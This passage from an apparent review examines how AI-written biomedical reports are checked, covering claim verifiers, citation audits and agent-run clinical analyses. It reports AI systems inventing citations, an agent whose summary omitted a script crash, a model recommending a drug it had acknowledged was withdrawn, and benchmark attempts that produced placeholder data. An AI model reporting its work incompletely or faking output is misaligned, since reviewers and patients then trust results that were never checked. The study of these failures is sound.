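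If a claim fails the check, the patient model generates a new reply using feedback that lists the relevant facts from the record. In one subset of conversations, the first retry corrected 23% of the flagged claims and the second corrected another 74%. For the remaining 3%, the system gave a stock reply with no medical content.

Mansouri and colleagues also tested the verifier directly on 200 claims that two clinicians had labelled. It caught 71 of 79 fabricated claims and wrongly flagged 5 of 121 sound ones. The eight claims it missed each contained an invented detail that resembled something in the record, such as a drug from a class the patient already took. The five false alarms came from colloquial descriptions that the software had linked to the wrong kind of entry.

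About 40% of the claims in this test were fabricated, and 7% of the verifier's flags were false alarms. If the verifier had the same sensitivity and specificity on a draft with only 10% false claims, about 29% of its flags would be false alarms.

A simulated patient is also an easy case because the record defines the truth completely, and the patient has no symptoms outside it. No database does this for biology, so a claim missing from a database may still be true.

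### Checking against a patient's record

Real hospital records are less complete. CuraView checks discharge summaries, the reports that hospitals write when patients leave, against each patient's own records. Ye, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, first have a language model convert the records into a knowledge graph, a network that links a patient to diagnoses, drugs, test results and other facts. For each sentence, the software retrieves the 20 most relevant items and their neighbours. A model then assigns one of four grades:

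| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Explicit support | The record lists the diagnosis. |
| E2 | Indirect support | The summary mentions diabetes, and the patient has long taken metformin. |
| E3 | No support | The summary mentions an operation that appears nowhere in the record. |
| E4 | Contradiction | The summary gives aspirin 325 mg, and the record gives 81 mg. |

The test used 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, some with errors inserted by another agent. A version of Qwen3-14B that Ye and colleagues trained for the task found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct. Its F1 score was 0.831, compared with 0.639 for a more standard method that retrieves text passages without a graph.

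Most of this difference comes from the model used and the errors counted, not from the graph. The ordinary method ran on a different model, Qwen3-Plus, and its score covered all the inserted errors, not just contradictions. When CuraView also used Qwen3-Plus and its score covered all errors, it scored 0.658, only 0.019 higher than the ordinary method. On the same measure, Qwen3-14B scored 0.777 even without extra training, so the choice of model mattered more than the graph.

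CuraView was much weaker on invented facts, because a record rarely contains anything that contradicts an event that never happened. The trained model's F1 score was 0.111 for invented facts, compared with 0.594 for medication errors. When Ye and colleagues ran the system on 25 summaries written by the medical model Meditron-7B, it flagged 45 of 154 sentences, 38 of them as invented facts. No doctor reviewed the flags, so the resulting hallucination rate of 29% is a rough estimate at best.

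Missing evidence is hard to interpret, as one false alarm from CuraView shows. A summary correctly stated that a patient had received an intravenous infusion for dehydration. CuraView marked the statement as unsupported because the infusion was not in the list of procedures, although the discharge instructions implied it.

### Checking against current drug regulation

Drug safety information changes, and a model may recommend a drug that is no longer on the market. *Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) introduces 103 multiple-choice questions to test for this. In each, the option that best fits the condition is a drug that regulators have withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning on a US drug label.

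Their system assigns five roles to one model. A router sends medical questions to a clinical agent and other questions to a general chat agent. The clinical agent chooses an option, and an extractor takes the drug and the condition from its answer. A safety auditor then searches the web for regulatory action on that drug. If it finds a ban, the clinical agent must choose again, up to three times, or decline to recommend anything. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer.

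| Model | Single prompt | Five-role system |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 99.0% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.1% | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.3% | 35.9% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 99.0% | 35.9% |

The reduction is large and similar for all five models, but the comparison gave the new system an advantage. The single prompt told the model to end with "The correct option is" and a letter, which made it hard to refuse. The clinical agent's instructions allowed it to state that no safe option existed. Some of the improvement may come from this permission rather than the search.

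The test also has no questions with safe correct answers, so a system that refused every question would get a perfect safety score. The test therefore can't show how often the auditor would block a suitable drug. This matters because doctors still prescribe many drugs with boxed warnings, and some of the answers counted as unsafe may be reasonable treatments.

Outdated training data may not be the main cause of the unsafe answers either. Two of the drugs, the painkillers rofecoxib and valdecoxib, left the market in 2004 and 2005, long before these models existed. Their training data probably covered the withdrawals, but the models didn't apply that information to a question that asked only which option treated the condition.

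Even with the search, more than a third of the answers were unsafe. Only 74% to 86% of calls to the agents produced a usable output.

### How a lookup can fail

To check a claim about quenorin, a verifier must first match the name in the text to a database entry. It may fail to match a brand name, or it may pick a related substance. In *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, Joy and Su (2026) describe a case in which a system returned chloramphenicol palmitate, a chemical derivative, instead of the antibiotic chloramphenicol.

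A reference built by a language model can also contain matching errors. In one patient's graph, CuraView initially created three nodes for the same patient, and only 42% of the graph's entries were accurate. After Ye and colleagues rewrote the instructions, the graph had one patient node and 91% of its entries were accurate. CuraView's F1 score for detecting contradictions rose from 0.553 to 0.791.

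When a database is incomplete, a missing entry can look like evidence against a claim. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by checking both whether the retrieved text supports a claim and whether a knowledge graph makes it plausible. The paper compared a graph that covered 62.7% of the pairs of terms in its claims with one that covered 94.2%.

For answers by the medical model Meditron3-8B, the text check alone marked 14.6% of claims as contradicted. Adding the smaller graph raised this to 27.3%, while adding the larger one raised it to only 15.7%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to false contradictions where the smaller graph had gaps. This is plausible but not certain, because the two graphs also use different scoring methods. For Med-Qwen2-7B, adding the smaller graph instead halved the rate, from 20.7% to 10.4%.

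To fix this, the system uses the graph only when the text strongly supports a claim and the graph strongly conflicts with it. For example, it checked the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages didn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous reaction, so the text check gave the claim a 93% probability of being supported. The graph gave it a plausibility of only 5%, which brought the combined score down to 18%, and the system rejected the claim. With this rule, the rate for Meditron3-8B fell to 13.5%. In a separate comparison with human judgements, adding the graph raised agreement from 63.4% to 69.8%, so the system still disagreed with people on about 30% of the claims.

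A saved copy of a database goes out of date, just as a model's training data does. The Enrichr pathway collections that GeneAgent uses date from 2019 to 2022, so they would lack gene functions discovered later. Live searches avoid this problem but make results harder to reproduce, so a system should record the date and version of each source it consults.

A verifier can find the right record and still ignore it. In one conversation that Osama and colleagues recorded, ChatGPT-5.3 found that a drug had been taken off the market, acknowledged this and recommended the drug anyway. General models may not be the best choice for comparing claims with evidence. *VerifAI* (2026), which describes a search engine that checks its answers against the research abstracts it cites, reports that smaller models trained for this task clearly outperformed GPT-4 on biomedical tests.

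Adding correct facts to a prompt can also cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. Joy and Su tested a system that queries 61 biomedical sources and adds the results to the prompt before the model answers, rather than checking the answer afterwards. On 798 questions about which gene explains a drug's effect, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 78.6%. With the retrieved facts, it corrected 119 wrong answers but missed 49 questions it had answered correctly without them. The smaller GPT-4o mini gained more, rising from 51.0% to 75.8%, with 245 answers corrected and 47 made wrong.

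Joy and Su found that when retrieval made GPT-4o mini's answers worse, it was usually because the sources lacked the relevant link or because less specific facts obscured it. On 842 questions that asked for a drug acting on a given disease through a given biological process, retrieval did not consistently help either model.

### New findings and familiar facts

Database checks can flag true claims that the databases do not cover. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026) defines an unsupported claim as one whose relation is missing from the retrieved part of its graph, so a true discovery remains unsupported until someone adds it. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in GeneAgent, which sometimes rejected an accurate process name because its databases did not cover it.

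If quenorin did lengthen survival in colon cancer, no database would show it yet, so an agent that deleted every unsupported sentence would delete the study's main finding. A verifier therefore needs separate labels, as CuraView has, for claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it doesn't cover. Claims in the second group need testing by other means.

The opposite problem occurs when a database supports a claim that has little to do with the study. Wang and colleagues also ran GeneAgent on seven gene sets from mouse melanoma cells and compared its answers with reference names from a pathway database. For one set, the reference name was "Bacterial invasion of epithelial cells", and GeneAgent gave exactly this answer, which counted as a success. The genes do appear in that pathway, but the experiment was about skin cancer, not infection. The reference name for two other sets was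 "Coronavirus disease 2019".

A name that the databases support can also describe only part of a gene set. GeneAgent named one set of 49 genes "cytosolic ribosome", which fitted 13 of them and left out the genes for mitochondrial ribosomes.

The same thing could happen with the report on quenorin. "Quenorin lowers blood sugar" would pass a check against any pharmacology database, but it is not evidence that the drug affects survival. To catch this error, the verifier has to check whether the study's own data support the conclusion, as well as whether each sentence is true.

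## Do the cited papers exist and support the claims?

Many claims in a research report rest on papers, and database entries cannot confirm what a paper found. Agents that search the literature as they write now mostly cite real papers, but the papers often don't support the sentences that cite them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on general research questions. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

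A citation has to pass four tests, and each needs a different check.

| Test | How a citation in the quenorin report could fail | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| The paper exists | Nobody ever published the trial that the report cites. | A search for the title or identifier |
| Its details are right | The title is correct, but the identifier belongs to a paper on blood pressure. | A comparison of the record with the reference |
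| It supports the sentence | The report cites a trial for longer survival, but the trial found no difference. | The relevant passage of the full text |
| It is a fair choice | The report cites one small favourable study and omits a larger contrary trial, or cites a study that its journal has retracted. | A wider search, including retraction notices |

### Papers that do not exist

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The study therefore measures invented references that authors, and often journals, failed to catch, rather than how often agents invent them.

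Software searched for each reference's title in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of them. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to non-academic sources and repaired garbled titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search resolved some of the rest. Some real papers still fail to match, for example because no catalogue lists them. Since this also happened before ChatGPT, Zhao and colleagues counted only the rise in unmatched references above the pre-ChatGPT level. This method estimates how many references are invented but doesn't identify which ones.

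By August 2025, an estimated 0.27% of references in PubMed Central (about one in 370) were invented, compared with 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers mainly social science. The steepest rise began in mid-2024 and had not levelled off when the data ended. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers mixed a few invented references with many real ones. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the journal version, so peer review caught few of them.

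These rates are probably too low. A title counted as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference that others had copied could pass. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as references in other papers. An agent that checks a title there could mistake such an entry for evidence that the paper exists, so it should look for a record of the paper itself.

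A letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues also found a steep rise. One in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). However, HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports only 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. The audit also covered earlier years, but its rate is probably lower mainly because it checked only references with a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit would have missed most invented references.

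Models invent far more citations when they cite from memory. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models. When at least three models gave the same citation, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. Agreement works well as a check because models seldom invent the same title. But a catalogue search tests more directly whether a paper exists, and requiring agreement probably favours famous papers.

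Search tools prevent most invented references, at least in short lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in response to requests for up to ten cardiology references. On requests for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh on the list. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search service, while DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39.

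An identifier may exist but belong to a different paper, as many did in *OpenBioRQ*. A lookup should compare the title, authors and year in the record with those in the reference. It should also recognise different versions of the same work. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, reviewers examined an AI-written review with 62 citations. The model had listed copies of one paper on different websites as separate references, which can make a single study look like several. Two of its sources were early versions that differed meaningfully from the published articles.

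### How a literature agent builds an answer

OpenScholar, an open-source system for answering questions from scientific papers, follows the usual steps. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) split 45 million open-access papers into 250-word passages. For each question, the system retrieves the 100 passages closest in meaning and adds results from keyword and web searches. A second model, the reranker, takes each passage together with the question and scores its relevance. For questions that need several papers, the ten best passages go to the writing model.

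The writing model drafts an answer in which each citation points to a specific passage. It then writes up to three comments on the draft, such as a note that a topic is missing. It searches again if necessary and revises the draft. Finally, it checks whether the passages support each statement that needs a citation.

In this last step, if a statement lacks a citation, the model looks for a passage to attach to it, but the system keeps the statement even if the model finds none. The same model writes and checks the answer, so it may repeat its own misreading. A stricter design would give a separate verifier only the sentence and the cited passage, and remove the sentence if the verifier found no support.

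*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes PaperQA, which works in a similar way but can also follow citations between papers. Larger biomedical systems use these tools as components. *Medea*, an agent that analyses molecular data to find treatments, has a literature module that searches for papers, screens them for relevance and uses OpenScholar to write a synthesis.

### Citation precision and recall

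Two measures summarise how well citations support a text:

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ sentences that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

Suppose the quenorin draft has ten sentences that need a citation. Eight of them have citations, and in six of those the cited passages fully support the sentence, so recall is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. The draft contains 12 citations, of which nine support their sentence, so precision is 75%. The F1 score combines the two:

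F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Deleting the four sentences that failed would raise recall to 100%, even if one of them contained the study's main finding. The scores also don't measure whether the cited papers are correct or whether the draft omits contrary evidence.

Asai and colleagues used these measures on questions that biomedical and neuroscience experts had written. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

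| System | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| PaperQA2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

Retrieval accounts for most of the improvement with GPT-4o in biomedicine, and OpenScholar's additional steps account for the rest. PaperQA2 did slightly better than OpenScholar in biomedicine, although it had to work with papers found by OpenScholar's search and Semantic Scholar. Even the systems with the best scores make many citation errors. *Nature* published the work in February 2026, according to Ai2, one of the institutes behind it, but the models in the table date from 2024. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers do not think such systems can fully automate literature synthesis.

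### Real pages that do not support the claim

Newer models still cite pages that don't support their claims. In Onweller and colleagues' test, nearly every GPT-5.4 link worked and 93.7% of its citations led to relevant pages, but only 47.7% supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of support, at 76.8%. A person who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic could easily trust a report from either model too much.

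The test was strict, which probably lowered these figures. A model judge compared each sentence with each cited page separately, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail against both. A citation at the end of a passage was also treated as citing support for all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge marked uncertain cases as failures.

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the rate at which citations supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models mix up facts when combining many sources. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

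*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of such errors inside three multi-agent systems that write reports on general topics. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on the small model gpt-oss-20b. For each agent, a model judge compared sampled sentences with the material the agent had received. The judge agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

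In AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets copied from single documents had lost important context. But 62.0% of the sentences in summaries that combined several documents contained a mistake, as did 70.8% of the sentences in research notes based on those summaries. These mistakes included missing citations and false statements. MS-Agent's summaries of single documents, written by GPT-5 nano, had a mistake rate of 0.9%. The systems used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining documents, but it suggests that agents should pass on original passages where they can.

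AI-Q's orchestrator, which writes the final report, made fewer mistakes than the research agent, yet Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator. Their method works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent that made an error. It would not count an error that the research agent had also made in the same sentence, so it may attribute too many errors to the orchestrator.

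Hirsch and colleagues then replaced the research notes with snippets from the cited pages. Across 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. When they instead told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, recall was 69.6% and precision was 91.0%. The standard errors for recall were between 3 and 4 points, so the recall gains of about 5 points could be due to chance.

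### What an abstract leaves out

A verifier can only check a claim against the text it has. When a paper is not open access, OpenScholar uses only the abstract, and *Medea*'s search step also forwards abstracts. Suppose the abstract of a quenorin study reports longer survival, but a table in the full text shows a benefit only in patients under 50. A claim that quenorin lengthens survival would pass a check against the abstract. The abstract is also unlikely to explain how the researchers counted time on the drug, which an agent would need to know to detect immortal time bias.

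An evaluation can also overstate a model's accuracy when the model reads only the start of each paper. One trial of data extraction gave OpenAI's o3 the first 10,000 characters of each article and reported perfect accuracy. Challener and O’Horo (2026), in *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, point out that every question could be answered from the abstract and none asked for an effect size or other quantitative result. A verifier should therefore record whether it read the full text, and label any claim it checked only against an abstract.

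### Extracted values compared with human work

Systematic reviews are a more demanding test because reviewers have to copy specific facts and numbers from every included study. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction by a version of Claude, checked by a person, with extraction done entirely by people in six ongoing reviews. Across 9,341 items, accuracy was 91.0% with Claude and 89.0% without it, and major errors were about equally common (2.5% and 2.7%). Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Most errors in both groups were missing items, which a reviewer could overlook when checking only the values the model filled in.

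Some tools also perform well without a human check. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports 93.1% accuracy for its system, otto-SR, on 4,495 data points, compared with 79.7% for human researchers. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) reports precision and recall of about 90% for Elicit and ChatGPT on 30 articles.

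Models perform much worse on harder material. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, on papers about dangerous infectious diseases. The models were fairly good at recognising that a paper contained relevant data, with average F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.80, but scored only 0.50 to 0.59 when they had to extract epidemiological values along with their context. A paper may give several fatality rates for different ages, places or degrees of illness. A model that attaches one of these rates to the wrong group has misattributed it, even though the number appears in the cited paper.

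*Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* found a similar pattern with Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Accuracy was 89% to 93% on simple categories but 3% to 16% on items that required judgement or information from several parts of a paper. The test required an exact match with the experts' answers, which exaggerates the drop. For one item, all four models scored zero because the answers were in a different format.

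People working alone also made mistakes in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, getting 11.0% of items wrong. If the human data used as a reference contain errors like these, even a perfect system will appear to make mistakes, so disagreements should be checked against the paper.

### When two real findings produce a false conclusion

Multi-hop questions require several linked facts. For example, to find which chromosome carries the gene behind a rare disease, an agent must first identify the gene and then look up its location. If it picks the wrong gene, the next search returns real passages about that gene, and the final answer may match those passages perfectly.

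*MedHopper* (Taktashov, Biziukova and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to limit such errors. It answers up to three intermediate questions, rejects vague answers and checks whether the retrieved text supports the final one. If a check fails, it writes a new search query, up to three times. The system answered 55% of 1,000 biomedical questions correctly, compared with 43% for an earlier version, although the scoring rejected some answers because of their wording. Each new search query must include the latest intermediate answer that the system accepted, so if that answer is wrong, the new searches will probably build on the error.

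A conclusion can also be unsupported when every cited paper exists and supports its part of the argument. Suppose one paper shows that quenorin lowers a certain protein in mice, and another shows that colon cancer patients with less of this protein live longer. The draft cites both for the claim that quenorin lengthens survival by lowering the protein. But the drug may not lower the protein in people, and low levels of it may be a sign of milder disease rather than the cause of longer survival.

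A verifier will approve the sentence if it only checks that each half appears in one of the papers. To catch the error, it has to treat the link between the two halves as a separate claim and check whether any source tested that link in the same kind of patient. If none did, the draft should present the link as a hypothesis. Errors of this kind made synthesis the weakest part of the Kosmos reports.

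### A fair choice from the literature

Citation precision and recall don't detect retracted papers or contrary trials that the agent never retrieved. A retracted paper usually keeps its identifier and much of its text, so it can still pass checks that it exists, that its details are correct, and that it supports the claim. A trial that the agent never retrieved does not appear in the report.

Search methods can make the selection of papers less balanced. OpenScholar's keyword search keeps the ten most cited papers for each search, and its reranker favours passages from highly cited papers, so a new trial that contradicts a famous one is at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with invented references tended to cite more prominent authors in their real references than similar papers did. They suggest that language models' recommendations favour established researchers.

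Systematic reviews reduce this problem by setting out in advance which studies qualify and then screening everything the search returns. In five reviews, otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for human researchers, and wrongly included about as few ineligible ones. When it reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane systematic reviews of medical evidence, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the additional studies may have appeared after those reviews. After people checked the data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

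For the quenorin report, the search agent could set its inclusion rules before reading any results, search specifically for trials that found no benefit, and check every cited paper for a retraction notice. It should also list the studies it excluded and why, so that a reviewer can see what the report leaves out.

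## Does running real code make a clinical data analysis correct?

No, running code on real data only ensures that a number came from a computation, which can still use the wrong patients, variables or model. In the most detailed clinical test so far, from September 2026, an agent completed 17 of 18 analyses of eye-clinic records. Only one of the 17 both included the correct eyes and left out a variable that the published analysis had excluded.

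### What execution guarantees

Running real code mainly guards against fabrication. An agent that has to submit its script and output file cannot easily report an analysis it never ran. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for biological data that enforces this rule. A planner assigns each step to a research agent or a coding agent. When the coding agent reports a table or figure, software confirms that the file exists, and a step that depends on heavy computation requires evidence that the code ran. If the planner replaces the whole plan, agents cannot present results from the old plan as results of the new one.

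The faulty quenorin analysis would pass all of these checks, because none of them covers when the code starts counting a patient's time on the drug.

Error messages reveal only some mistakes. *ClinAgent* (Yan, 2026) tested a set of tools for clinical-trial programming, including one that searches the logs of SAS, the statistical software most trial programmers use. In the logs from one trial, this tool found the single error and all seven warnings, with no false alarms. But such a tool finds only mistakes that make SAS print a message, and code that drops the wrong patients usually doesn't trigger one.

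### Eighteen analyses of the same eyes

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina that destroys central vision. The data cover 7,802 eyes and 118,255 visits to Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where patients received repeated injections into the eye. The original researchers had released their code and data, so each step of the analysis had a reference result.

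The agent ran 27 times. In nine runs, it only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received three outcomes to study, wrote its own statistical plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it received a detailed plan and had to follow it. Each group included three runs in each of three versions of the Claude app (Chat, Code and Cowork), which give the agent increasing freedom to act on a computer.

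One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The hazard ratio compares how quickly different eyes reach that level. Because reaching it is a good outcome, a ratio above 1 is favourable, unlike in the quenorin study. In the published analysis, each extra five letters that an eye could read at the start multiplied the rate of reaching 70 letters by 1.434. The table compares the 18 analyses.

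| Plan | Runs | Eyes included | Hazard ratio per five letters | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published analysis | – | 5,978 | 1.434 | – |
| Agent's own | All three Chat, all three Code | 5,794 | About 1.44 in five runs, after conversion | Boundary error (one script also crashed) |
| Agent's own | Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.427 | Neither main fault |
| Agent's own | Cowork 2 | 5,978 | 1.329 | Injection count in the model |
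| Agent's own | Cowork 3 | 5,794 | 1.427 | Boundary error |
| Supplied | Seven runs | 5,978 | 1.430–1.436 in four, 1.219–1.264 in three | Injection count in the model |
| Supplied | Cowork 2 | 5,809 | 1.261 | Injection count, and follow-up split into too many rows |
| Supplied | Cowork 3 | None | None | The run failed |

The boundary error came from code that tested for "more than" instead of "at least". It removed 184 eyes, or 3% of the total. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the six Chat and Code runs, but their results also list a seventh run with the same count.

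This mistake had little effect. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 to 2.04 years in every completed run, with or without the missing eyes. The error was therefore hard to notice, because the main results were nearly identical to the published ones. The same mistake could matter much more in a study where many patients fall exactly on the boundary.

When the agent was given a plan that spelled out who was eligible, seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes. But the agent included the number of injections in the survival model, even though the plan said to leave it out and explained why. Eyes that take longer to improve tend to receive more injections, so the count partly reflects the outcome being modeled. The hazard ratio was 12% to 15% too low in four of the eight runs, but close to the published value in the other four despite this error.

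Wu and colleagues suggest that models follow instructions to include something more reliably than instructions to leave something out. Their paper is somewhat inconsistent about this error, since a note to the results describes the injection count as a required variable that the agent failed to treat as changing over time. The code did not follow the plan under either description.

### Units and concordance

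Five of the runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075, which looks like a much weaker effect than 1.434. In fact they had measured the effect of one letter instead of five. Hazard ratios multiply, so the conversion is

1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44

Multiplying the 7.5% increase by five would give 1.375, which is too low. The agent's number was correct for its unit, but eye researchers normally report the effect of five letters. A reader who missed the unit would conclude that starting vision hardly matters.

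Concordance measures how well a survival model ranks patients. It is the share of patient pairs that the model put in the right order, counting only pairs in which we know who reached the outcome first. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The published model scored 0.749. One run scored 0.867, which would normally mean a better model. However, this run had switched from R to Python and divided the follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which inflated the score. Nothing in the model's output revealed the problem, and a reviewer who saw only the score would probably have taken it for an improvement.

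The same run got the direction of another effect backwards, reporting that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time. Its output described this result as paradoxical but still included an explanation for it.

### Would a team of agents have caught these errors?

The study tested one agent working alone, but its results show why some common team designs would work poorly. A majority vote among the nine runs that wrote their own plans would have chosen the wrong number of eyes, seven to two. Cross-checking two of these runs at random would not have been much better. Of the 36 possible pairs, 21 agree on the wrong number, 14 disagree, and only one agrees on the right number.

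The model seems to have had access to the correct figure, 5,978. It gave that number when Wu and colleagues asked about the published study in separate sessions without the data, possibly after searching the web. During the analysis, it reported 5,794 and did not flag the discrepancy.

A verifier that compares the written summary with the log would also have approved most of this work. In nearly every run, the summary reproduced the log accurately, including one summary that faithfully described a group of eyes the code had defined wrongly. In another run, a script crashed and the summary gave results from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash.

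A clinician also graded the 17 longer narratives on interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the published findings, and rated eight satisfactory on all three. But according to the study's tables, seven of those eight described an analysis that had lost the 184 eyes or included the injection count. Two narratives contained errors that could mislead a doctor. One contained the reversed effect on lasting good vision, and the other claimed that the drug aflibercept was better at helping eyes reach 70 letters, although the published study found no difference between drugs.

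The agent's plans were also a poor guide to the quality of its code. All nine named the right survival methods and proposed a landmark analysis to guard against immortal time bias, the error in the quenorin example. But two of the best plans led to some of the worst code. One plan specified vision as a continuous measure, and the script treated it as categorical and crashed. The least specific plan led to the only analysis with neither main fault. A good plan is no evidence of good code, though there were too few runs to conclude that good plans don't help.

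A verifier in a team therefore needs the script as well as the plan and the summary, and it should compare the model formula with the plan line by line. The study did not test such a verifier. It used a single dataset that people had already cleaned, so its error rates may not apply to messier hospital records. They also may not apply to newer models.

### Scores on biomedical data-analysis benchmarks

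Benchmarks cover more analyses, though few are clinical. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) classes BixBench, GenoTEX and BioDSA-1K as tests of short analyses. Newer benchmarks test much longer ones. Scores are high on the short tasks and much lower on the long ones.

| Benchmark | Task | Highest reported score | System and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench | Answer 205 questions by analysing supplied data | 82.4% | Bioinfoysis with Kimi-K2.6, September 2026 |
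| BixBench3 | Recreate 138 result files from the raw data of 20 published studies | 48% | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
| GeneBench-Pro | Work out known quantities from flawed, simulated data | 37.1% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

Bioinfoysis correctly answered 16 of the 18 BixBench questions on clinical research and biostatistics (95% confidence interval about 65% to 99%). Its developers also tested the system with parts removed, this time using GPT-5.4. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.2% when the planner could not revise its plan, to 56.6% without the shared memory, and to 42.4% without the library of written procedures for common analyses. The developers suggest that without the memory, a later agent may know that an analysis was done but not which patients it included. These tests did not include a single agent with the same memory and procedures, so they don't show that dividing the work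 among agents helped.

The software around a model also seems to matter in other tests. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for microscope images, cites a finding from BiomniBench, which grades each step of an analysis. In that finding, changing the software affected scores more than switching model generations did.

An answer marked wrong on BixBench can come from a valid analysis. When the Bioinfoysis team audited the benchmark, they found questions with several valid interpretations and reference answers that depended on unstated choices, such as which samples to leave out. An agent can also be marked correct for matching a questionable reference answer. In the eye study, Wu and colleagues found that the published model violated one of its statistical assumptions and did not account for patients who contributed more than one eye.

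BixBench3 reduces this ambiguity by specifying which methods the agent should use. Even so, the best of 13 models recreated fewer than half of the files closely enough to keep their main biological meaning. The average score was 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data and 0.10 on tasks with more than 100. The worst attempts often stopped early, repeated the same failed step or produced placeholder data. Wrongly configured methods were less common among them, probably because an agent has to complete most of an analysis before it can make that kind of mistake. If so, silent errors may make up a growing share of failures as agents get better at finishing analyses.

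*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) is the closest of the three to a test for silent errors. Li and Ho simulated the data for all 129 problems, so they know the correct answers. They designed the problems so that plausible but wrong methods give clearly different results. The agent is told what to estimate but not which method to use. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 16.0%. Models often noticed a warning sign in the data but continued with a method that the sign ruled out.

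Scores on these problems are rising quickly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, GPT-5 scored below 5% when work on the original version of the benchmark began. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 Sol score is slightly higher than the June figure, so differences of a few points may reflect changes in the test. OpenAI makes both the benchmark and the highest-scoring models.

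### Counting patients before the analysis

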